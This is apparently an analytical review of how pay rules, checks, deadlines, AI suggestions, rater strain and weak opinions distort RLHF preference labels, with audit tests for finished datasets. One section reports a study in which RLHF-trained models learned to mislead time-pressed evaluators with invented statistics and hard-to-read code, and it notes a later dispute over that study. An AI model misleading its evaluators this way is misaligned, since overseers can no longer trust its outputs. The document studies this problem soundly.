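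The company uses a reward model to find them cheaply. It scores every pair with the model and keeps those where the model predicts the better response with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. Not all of those labels came from people, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the six.

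Ninety people joined the experiment through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered nine questions about which of two responses was safer, and two of them were golden questions. Participants who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 participants, the golden questions looked like the others. For the other 45, the same golden questions included an instruction to choose a particular response. The table gives accuracy on the seven remaining questions, measured against the dataset's existing labels.

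| Type of golden question | Participants who got both right | Participants who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate from less accurate participants by 11 points, against 7 for the others. This gives limited support to the advice to make golden questions look like normal work, because with seven questions each, a single answer changes a person's accuracy by 14 points. The added instruction could also contradict the task. In one published example, it told participants to choose a response that explained how to make a former partner feel bad about themselves, when the task was to choose the safer response. Someone who read both responses carefully but missed the last sentence of the prompt would have failed.

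All 90 participants could earn the bonus, so the experiment didn't test whether a bonus makes people more careful. It also used only questions on which a reward model assigned at least 90% probability to the recorded answer. The finding is about sorting people on clear questions of safety, and is little evidence of how golden questions affect labels on matters of taste.

The effect on close calls depends on which check the company uses. The table below compares four invented raters who choose between warm and terse responses. The expert chooses the warm response 70% of the time on any pair, regardless of which response the rater chooses. Careful raters repeat their own answer 99% of the time and get 95% of golden questions right. The warm response is correct on half of the golden questions.

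| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Repeats own answer | Gets a golden question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, chooses warm 70% of the time | 58% | 99% | 95% |
| Careful, chooses warm 30% of the time | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses warm | 70% | 100% | 50% |

Agreement with an expert is the worst of these measures for preference data. It ranks a careful rater who disagrees with the expert below one who chooses at random, and it gives the highest score to a rater who applies a fixed rule. Self-consistency is fair to careful raters whatever their taste, but it can't detect a fixed rule. Golden questions detect both random choices and fixed rules without penalising taste, provided their answers are clear. The pass mark also has to allow for mistakes, since a rater who is right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten.

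Golden questions need a clear right answer, so they cannot reward care on close calls. Raters who can spot them have nothing to gain from thinking about the other items, while those who can't may suspect that every item has an official answer and try to guess it. Such guessing is hypothetical, but it would distort labels in the same way as a bonus for matching the majority.

Choosing golden questions with a reward model can also pass earlier raters' biases on to new raters. If earlier raters favoured long answers, the model will have learned to score them higher, and one answer may be much longer in some of the pairs it ranks with the most certainty. New raters would then have to choose the longer answer in those pairs to earn their bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the model's selection, which would help if the experts do not share the bias.

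### Paying for more agreement than expected

The main reply to these objections comes from peer prediction, a family of payment rules that compare raters' reports with each other and try to make honesty the best-paid strategy. Simple output agreement fails because raters can all give the same answer without reading anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove that incentive by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach anyway:

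payment = (1 if they agree on a shared item, otherwise 0) − (agreement expected from their answers to unrelated items)

Suppose two raters always choose the first response. They earn 1 for agreeing on the shared item, but their other answers are also always "first", so their expected agreement is 1 and the payment is zero. Two raters who flip coins agree half the time and have an expected agreement of one half, so they also earn nothing on average.

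Honest raters do better if their judgements vary with the items. If the software shuffles the order of the responses, so that the better one comes first half the time, and 90% of raters prefer the better one, two honest raters agree on 82% of items. Each chooses the first response half the time, so their expected agreement is 50% and their average payment is 0.32. If only 55% prefer the more popular response, the average payment falls to 0.005. This scheme, too, offers almost no reward for thinking about a close call.

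Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays raters more. Their proof assumes that every item is either good or bad and that careful raters are more likely than not to judge it correctly. They note that some other peer-prediction methods are meant for cases with no true answer, where an honest person may be in the minority.

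The dissenter from the earlier example shows why this assumption matters. She prefers B but knows that 70% of her colleagues will choose A on this particular item. If the expected agreement is 50%, she earns 0.2 on average by reporting A and loses 0.2 on average by reporting B. Subtracting expected agreement removes the reward for blind agreement, but raters can still earn more by predicting their colleagues' answers.

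Preference comparisons raise a further difficulty. Schemes that use unrelated items generally treat all items as interchangeable, whereas comparisons are linked. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C as well. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn that link into a payment rule. When a rater compares A with B, the rule looks up two colleagues who compared a third response, C, with each of them. If A is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The rule scores each report as +1 if the rater preferred the first item of the pair and −1 otherwise:

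payment = (report on A vs B) × (report on C vs B) − (report on A vs B) × (report on C vs A)

If everyone always chooses the first item, the payment is 1 − 1, which is again zero. Suppose instead that A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. If the colleagues answer honestly, a rater who reports A earns 0.49 on average, and one who reports B loses 0.49 on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays them more. The rule may require up to six times as many comparisons as the company would otherwise collect, because each comparison needs suitable partners. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data on people's sushi and music preferences. The data did not fit their assumptions perfectly, but honest reports still earned more than false ones.

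The proof assumes that a rater's own judgement is their only clue to which response colleagues will favour. Chatbot responses do not fit this assumption well, because raters can see at a glance which one is longer or has more bullet points. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters who all choose the longer response will always agree. If the longer response comes first half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so they earn 0.5 per item, compared with 0.32 for the honest raters above. They also save the time it would take to read the responses.

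Comparing responses in threes doesn't stop raters from being rewarded for always choosing the longer response, because lengths are transitive too. If everyone does this and the lengths are in random order, Chen and colleagues' rule pays two-thirds of a point on average, the same as it would pay honest raters who all ranked the responses identically. Honest raters who sometimes disagree would earn less.

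However, one rater has to start picking the longer response while the others are still honest. That rater earns nothing if length is unrelated to quality, but length is often related to what people like. Suppose the longer response is the more popular one on 65% of items. Under the subtraction rule, the lone rater then earns 0.12 per item for almost no work, and may prefer that to earning 0.32 by reading. The more raters do this, the more the rest can earn by joining them.

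In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider students who grade essays and can judge length, formatting and grammar at a glance. They prove that when raters can see such a cue, no payment rule that uses only their reports, and works without knowing in advance how their judgements vary, can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium that pays every rater the most. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes a rule for people who rank items, with a similar limit. Its strongest guarantee holds only if raters cannot coordinate on an "external indexing of items", and an ordering by length seems to be such an index.

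It is less clear whether real raters would coordinate like this. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed, citing three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Most raters can't talk to all their colleagues, which makes deliberate collusion difficult. But raters can all choose the longer answer without talking, and raters on some projects do share forums and chat groups.

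Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator judges a random share of items and raters are paid for matching those judgements. For the remaining items, raters receive a flat amount. They show that this needs fewer trusted judgements than combining the same checks with peer prediction, under a condition that holds for all the relevant peer-prediction rules they know of. One of their teams used the scheme to grade a large class over three years and reported that it worked well. It suits essays with a standard of quality, and it would suit the factual parts of chatbot rating. When used for preferences, it reintroduces the expert check and gives raters an incentive to answer as the expert would.

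### Instructions and training

Instructions can create agreement among people who have no strong view. In an invented example, 40% of raters see no real difference between two answers, and 55% of the others prefer the longer one. If the undecided raters split evenly, the longer answer wins with 53% of labels, and two raters agree 50.2% of the time. If the developer then tells raters to choose the shorter answer when in doubt, the longer answer's share falls to 33% and agreement rises to 55.8%. This works if the developer wanted a policy of brevity, but if the aim was to learn what people like, the developer has recorded the wrong winner, and the higher agreement makes that result look more reliable.

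Raters may also change their labels when told what the labels are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people often changed their labels when they believed these would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. These raters may be sincere, but their labels record what they think an AI should do, which can differ from the response they would rather receive.

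Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further and trained people to choose according to a formula. Any RLHF method assumes a rule that turns a person's goals into choices, and if people don't follow that rule, the method will infer the wrong goals. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic rule. This team instead tried to get people to follow the assumed rule, and defends this as a way to improve the data. In its view, training changes how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves.

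The experiments used a delivery game in which participants compared two short routes for a vehicle. One rule, partial return, adds up the points each route earned. The other, regret, measures how far each route fell short of the best possible play. A route that picks up a few coins while heading away from the destination can win under partial return and lose under regret.

In one experiment, 124 people compared routes, and some of them saw each route's points or regret on the screen. Nobody told those participants to use the figure, but their choices moved towards the rule it came from. In another experiment, the team taught two groups to calculate one of the figures each and practise choosing by it. Each group had ten participants after the team replaced those who failed checks on attention or understanding, and each participant compared 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their rule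 more closely than an untrained group did. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some rules and settings but not others.

Following the rule more closely did not always produce a better reward function. Training people in regret produced better reward functions when the learning method also assumed regret. Training them in partial return made their choices fit the assumed rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. In a new game, people trained in partial return kept following the rule, while those trained in regret did not, perhaps because the extra calculation had tired them.

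The defence is persuasive for the delivery game. The researchers taught everyone the scoring system, so they knew the true goal and could check whether people's choices conveyed it. A company that collects preferences between chatbot responses can't check this. Training might help its raters express their tastes more clearly, or it might replace those tastes with the formula, and either way the labels would become more consistent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most language-model training uses single responses, where the difference between their rules largely disappears. Their work is better evidence that a short course can change what people choose than that it improves preference data.

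### Suggestions from a shared tool

Raters who see the same suggestion before answering may agree because of the suggestion. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*. Their task was video labelling, which differs from preference labelling but is similarly open to interpretation. Eighteen volunteers divided clips into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on five clips with segments suggested by an AI model and five without. Six people labelled each clip, three with suggestions and three without.

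Suggestions cut the average time per clip by 23% and raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. To check whether the suggestions had pulled people away from their own judgement, the researchers compared each person's labels with a consensus of all six. The assisted labels scored 0.64 and the unassisted ones 0.63. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions reduced noise without distorting what people saw.

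The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. The study found no shift, but it could have missed one because half of the people who formed the consensus had seen the suggestions. If the model marks a segment as normal, all three assisted volunteers might accept this while two of the three unassisted ones call it abnormal. The consensus is then "normal" by four votes to two, and the assisted volunteers match it perfectly, even though most people working alone disagreed with the model. A consensus of only unassisted volunteers would have been a fairer baseline.

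It also found that segments made with suggestions were more coherent when measured by an AI model from the same family as the one that made the suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that this measure favours the assisted labels. The result would be the same whether people had drifted towards the model's view of the clips or had just become less erratic.

In preference data, a shared suggestion could come from a model's draft verdict on the screen, or from a chatbot that raters consult on their own. Like a bonus for matching the majority, it pulls labels towards one response, but that response need not be the one most raters prefer. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A, the tool suggests B, and raters accept its suggestion on 30% of labels. A's share of labels falls to 38.5%, so B wins even though most raters prefer A, and agreement between raters rises from 50.5% to 52.6%.

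## How time limits, strain and weak opinions change what raters choose

A deadline too short for checking can shift many raters' labels in the same direction, even when nobody suggests an answer to them, because hurried raters rely on what they can see at a glance, and they all see the same things. Distressing work might also shift many raters' labels at once by changing their mood. Either pressure should matter most where raters had no firm preference. Researchers have measured how often people with little time approve wrong answers, but the effect of distressing work is so far only a hypothesis.

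### Judging by what is quick to see

Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two medical answers, each citing six papers. Opening a paper and finding the relevant passage takes two minutes, so checking every citation would take 24 minutes. But the rater can see within seconds which answer is longer, which sounds more confident and which has neater references. Relying on these features does little harm if they correlate with quality, but if they don't, the deadline makes the label measure these features instead of quality.

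In an invented example, response A is correct, while response B is longer and contains an error that raters can find only by checking. Among raters who check, 90% choose A, but 70% of those who skip checking choose B.

| Share of raters who check | Share choosing A | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 10% | 36% | 54% |

When few raters check the answers, they choose the wrong one more often than the right one. Measuring agreement between raters does not reveal this, because agreement is slightly higher when a tenth of them check than when half do.

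*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or wordy. Citations seem likely to have the same effect, because a list of references looks like research whether or not it supports the text.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimated how citations relate to people's choices between answers to scientific questions. It used SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with only 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. Its regression related each choice to several differences between the two answers at once, including length and how much content was unique to one answer. It measured the variety of citations by entropy, so eight citations score 3 if each is to a different paper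 and 0 if all are to the same one. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, for each standard deviation by which it exceeded the other answer on a given measure.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
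| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

These raters tended to prefer answers with fewer references, so they were not simply counting them. With variety held fixed, an extra citation is usually a repeat, and the raters may have disliked the clutter. The penalty for mismatches is sensible, and a missing entry takes little time to spot. Length had a large effect in one dataset and almost none in the other, so auditors can't assume that hurried raters always favour the longer answer.

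Hou and colleagues analysed only answers with at least one citation, so the study cannot show whether merely having citations wins votes. It is also correlational, and the regression does not include how long raters took. The raters could open the sources, but some may only have glanced at the list. Four language models that judged the same answers could not open the sources. In SciArena they favoured varied citations by 5 to 8 points, much more than people did, as one might expect of judges that could assess the sources only by appearance. But in ResearchQA the estimate for people was higher than for the two models with a clear effect.

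### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues had people judge, under short deadlines, answers that were definitely right or wrong. In the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the correct answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned more than incorrect ones, with $3 versus $1.50 in the reading task.

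The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared a model's output before and after RLHF. They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
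|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, yet evaluators approved more of their output. If evaluators had run out of time and guessed between the two options, they would have been wrong about half the time. Their error rate was 58.5%, so something in the arguments must have steered them towards the wrong answer.

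Some arguments included invented statistics, and one evaluator cited these as the reason for agreeing. An evaluator with more time could have checked whether the figures were in the passage. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which these programs often passed. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since evaluators in the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output.

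Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit by giving another group, say, an hour for the same passages, so their study can't show how many of the errors came from lack of time. The task-specific reward model was also trained on judgments people made without a time limit, so haste in those labels cannot explain why the arguments became persuasive.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed how the models learned to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, the model received only the opening of each story, usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

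This is a serious objection to the idea that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less to someone auditing labels. The evaluators still read those arguments and approved the wrong answers, regardless of how the model came to write them, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. The models were small even for 2024, at about seven billion parameters, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

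### Pay and deadlines in other rating work

Time limits often come with a pay rule that adds to the time pressure. *Counting on Consensus* briefly reviews research on both. A flat rate per task rewards haste and can leave slow or careful workers with very low hourly wages. If the careful workers then quit, the pay rule also creates a selection effect.

According to the review, bonuses for accuracy can help, but this depends on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. That is another reason not to rely on them for close comparisons. The review also warns that rewards can crowd out workers' own motives, such as curiosity.

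The review reports that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement "for the wrong reasons". Whether agreement rises should depend on how divided careful raters would be on the item. Suppose haste leads 70% of raters to choose the longer response, so that two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time. That is up from 50.5% if careful raters would have split 55 to 45, but down from 82% if 90% of them would have chosen the same response. An auditor who sees agreement rise after deadlines tighten should therefore first check the items on which careful raters would be closely divided.

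Fatigue may affect preference data differently from time pressure. The review reports that long sessions without breaks make raters' answers more variable. More erratic answers move each response's share of choices towards 50%, whereas hurried raters who rely on the same cue raise the share of whichever response has it.

All this evidence is indirect. The review gives each finding a sentence at most, one of the studies concerned image classification, and others date from 2008 and 2011. These findings are good reasons to test how a deadline affects preference labels, but an auditor can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

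### Labels from people with no firm view

A rater with plenty of time may still have no preference to report. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions had little relation to the answers they had given months earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, note that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

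A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Paul Slovic described this in 1995. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier found that people may choose A over B yet score B higher when they rate the two on a numerical scale. A rater comparing a blunt reply with a gentle one might do the same, thinking of the time the blunt reply saves during one task and the feelings it could hurt during the other.

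Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from weak preferences by asking whether the content offers any basis for a preference. A routine greeting offers none, so varying scores for it suggest non-attitudes. People can legitimately judge a neutral reply to a political question in several ways, so a rater who wavers may be weighing real considerations. They accept that a rater who would choose A in 75% of settings has a weak preference that is worth training on. They also concede that the two categories overlap in practice.

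If the form accepts only A or B, a developer cannot tell which answers reflect firm opinions. Suppose everyone in one pool of 100 raters is indifferent and picks at random, while in another pool 50 people firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. In both pools, A gets about half the labels, raters agree with each other about half the time, and a reward model would learn a score difference of about zero. To tell the pools apart using this form, the developer would have to ask the same people again, because about half of the first pool would change their answers. Adding a tie button would also help if the developer keeps the ties. Hou and colleagues dropped them from SciArena, which suited their question about what makes an answer win but removed the clearest record of indifference.

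Raters without a firm view should also be the easiest to steer. Suppose a cue such as greater length adds 0.4 to a response's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. This raises the chance of choosing that response from 50% to 60% for a rater with no preference, but only from 95% to 97% for a rater who already strongly favored it, and from 5% to 7% for one who strongly favored the alternative.

The calculation assumes that the cue has the same weight for everyone, but psychology also gives a reason to expect the same pattern. In John Zaller's account of political opinion, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from those that are on their mind. One more consideration in favour of B changes little if nearly all of a rater's considerations favour A, but it can decide the answer if they are evenly balanced. Deadlines, bonuses and reviewers' hints should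 therefore distort ratings most when the choice is close, which is also where checks on raters work worst.

### Defending a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a switch. Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers on Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 95% on earlier work. Each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the response the participant had picked and asked for a written reason.

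On four of those pages, the software showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response, so participants had to rely on memory. A participant counted as detecting the swap only if they wrote that this was not the response they had picked, and criticising it was not enough. Two language models classified the written reasons by this rule, and their classifications matched in every case.

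Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. That is close to the 87% missed in the original 2005 experiment, in which Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces. Wu's confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 swaps as independent, but the 18 detections came from only 11 people, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Wu also used language models to work out which response each written reason described, and then had the results checked by hand.

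| What the written reason described | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the wrong response was on the page | 18 | 9% |
| The response the participant had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

In one swap, a participant picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed a different response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

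Wu presents the experiment as a challenge to the assumption that raters' preferences are stable. But 69 of the reasons participants gave matched their original choice, which suggests that people can fail to notice a swap and still have had a preference. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Wu counts 40% of participants as showing some awareness, and nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may also have trusted what the page showed over their own memory.

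The 42 participants' reasons that praised the rejected response are better evidence of weak preferences, but people can like something about one response and still prefer the other. They may also forget which of two similar responses they chose and still prefer one of them. A fairer test would be to show people the same pairs again and check whether they make the same choices, which Wu lists as future work.

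The 91% also isn't an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice, and an ordinary platform records the choice as soon as the rater clicks. Wu argues that people who don't object to a swap produce a corrupted training signal, but that would happen only if the platform itself recorded the wrong response.

Wu adds that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But stable raters with different tastes could produce the same figure. If two thirds of people prefer the same response in each pair, two people drawn at random will agree about 56% of the time.

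The experiment is more useful as a warning about the written reasons that many projects collect to explain labels. Participants gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made, and these were no shorter than their reasons for real ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a sensible reason beside a label drove the choice. Earlier studies that Wu cites found that swapped choices influenced later ones, so telling raters that they preferred something may change what they prefer next.

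Wu says weak preferences are the most susceptible to this kind of switch, but that finding comes from a separate experiment with language models. Wu did not measure how strongly the 50 people preferred their choices.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Long exposure to distressing work might change preferences more slowly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain changes a rater's state (their mood, attention and emotional control while judging). Individual good and bad days would largely cancel out in a big dataset, but raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material might well react alike.

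Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. Raters might spend part of their time moderating violent or abusive content and carry the strain into their preference work. Rachael Sawyer's account of GlobalLogic shows that a rater's duties can include such moderation. Or the prompts in the preference task might concern self-harm, abuse or another crisis. Task histories could reveal the first, if labels shift after a spell of moderation. The second should appear as a shift in labels within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

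They also predict that strained raters will prefer responses that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay advice. They reason that people use their own feelings as information when they judge, and that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. The opposite is also plausible, because a rater who has read about abuse all morning might grow impatient with effusive sympathy and choose the brisker reply. If some raters react one way and some the other, much of the effect would cancel out.

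From the hypothesis they derive five predictions:

1. The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating responses.
2. Models show this validating style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and become alike on neutral ones.
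4. On distress prompts, affected models validate the user far more than they redirect them towards help or solutions, compared with models trained under standard conditions.
5. On prompts that could call for either a safety refusal or emotional support, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about raters. Testing it requires records that companies keep private, though an auditor with stable rater codes and the order of items could try. The other four predictions concern finished models, which differ for many reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk name four rival explanations for differences in emotional style. A company may want its model to be emotionally engaging, or features such as voice may make the model seem warmer. Users may read emotions into a model however it behaves. Instructions or further training added after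 RLHF may also change its manner.

The first of these rival explanations poses a particular problem for the second prediction, which contrasts the hypothesis with training that makes a model equally warm on every topic. A company that deliberately taught its model to be gentle with grieving users would also produce the predicted pattern, even if its raters were content.

The hypothesis would be weakened if the mix of labels stayed stable over time after the auditor allowed for changes in prompt topics, model versions and instructions, or if individual raters showed no drift within a session. It would also be weakened if an apparent drift disappeared after the auditor accounted for ordinary changes in how the work was run.

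Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from preference raters. They rely on public evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, and on signs that preference raters work under similar arrangements. They also plan a pilot study on public models, but it would only test whether their measures of emotional style work, and could not show that strained raters caused that style.

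Even a drift in the predicted direction could have causes other than strain. Suppose raters choose the more validating reply 52% of the time in the first hour of a shift and 60% in the fourth. Strain could explain the increase, but so could ordinary tiredness. If the fourth hour also had twice as many prompts about grief, the raters may not have changed at all, because the more validating reply may have been the better one for those prompts.

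## Testing preference data that have already been collected

An auditor can test a finished dataset for process distortion without collecting new data, but the dataset's records limit which tests are possible. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater codes, but usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what raters had read earlier. The table lists the main tests, roughly in order of the records they need.

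| Test | Records needed besides the labels | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Rater codes and the text of each item | How often a rater answers the same item differently |
| Grouping | Team and vendor codes, and items that several raters judged | Share of variation between groups, and agreement beyond what the item predicts |
| Item shifts | Item types as well | Difference between groups on one type of item, after matching raters on the others |
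| Drift and breaks | Timestamps and dated rules | Change within a session or at a known date |
| Traces of the work | Opening times, display order, check scores or cursor movements | Fast against slow choices, share choosing the first position, counts around a pass mark |
| Comparison across datasets | A second collection | Difference in how strongly each favours some feature |

### Repeated and near-identical items

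The simplest test is to find items that the same rater judged twice and count how often the two answers differ. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM's 100-point scores for chatbot responses and PluriHarms' 100-point scores for the harmfulness of prompts.

To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They set the similarity threshold at 0.90 for PRISM and lowered it to 0.70 for PluriHarms, because no PluriHarms rater scored the same prompt twice. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores.

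| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figure of 19.9% is doubtful. In a robustness check in the same paper, at the same 0.90 threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The higher figure fits the rest of the table better. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce the overall average of 23.7. An auditor who wants to use PRISM as a benchmark should recompute the rate from the public data.

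The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, which is that it counts some correct ratings as inconsistent. All 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs one prompt asks for something worse than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results come from raters who correctly scored the worse prompt much higher. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of raters gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17% gave scores more than 30 points apart.

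This is the most common false alarm in tests of near-identical items, since software can treat two prompts as similar when they deserve different answers. Even the pairs judged equivalent are debatable. In one, both prompts ask for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but raters scored the first wording 15 points higher on average. The first wording may have sounded more alarming, or its explicit reference to ignoring alarms may have made it a slightly different request. The other two pairs judged equivalent had almost no average gap.

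Exact repeats avoid this problem. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores within a pair differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences the rater constructed on the spot, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

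These 44 cases cannot show how often scores for exact repeats differ, because the researchers selected cases in which they did. The classification is also partly circular, because it assumes that nobody has a stable preference about a greeting. Identical exchanges may also have followed different conversations. One rater scored a chatbot's agreement to change the topic from slavery at 90 and then at 59, but whether changing it was a good idea could depend on what the two had already said.

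#### Consistency near the top of the scale

The finding that consistent raters gave higher harm scores does not come from repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater who had scored at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores

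A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13.2 points higher than raters above it did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The 13.2 points are the gap between two halves of the pool, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size and weight, dropping one moves the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

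A careless rater can also have a low ratio. The self-harm theme, for example, might contain both a worried parent's question and a request for dangerous instructions. A rater who scores both 90 will have a lower ratio than one who scores them 20 and 90, but may have read them less closely.

The upper limit of the scale can also make strict raters look consistent. Dividing by the rater's own variance removes the most obvious form of this effect, because someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 has a small variance in both the numerator and the denominator. But the effect remains within serious themes. Suppose two raters judge ten prompts identically, except that the strict one adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100.

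| Invented scores | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Five serious prompts | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 |
| Five mild prompts | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Ratio on the serious prompts | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Ratio on the mild prompts | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Both raters are equally steady, but the strict one looks more than twice as consistent as the other on serious prompts and less consistent on mild ones. If strict raters have lower ratios in serious themes but higher ratios in mild ones, the limit of the scale explains at least part of the correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues report the correlation for all themes together, so their result does not rule this out.

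The appendix doesn't explain how its counts lead to the finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped. The researchers drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Small panels also disagree by chance. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. An auditor who repeats this analysis should therefore first count how many verdicts flip between two random panels.

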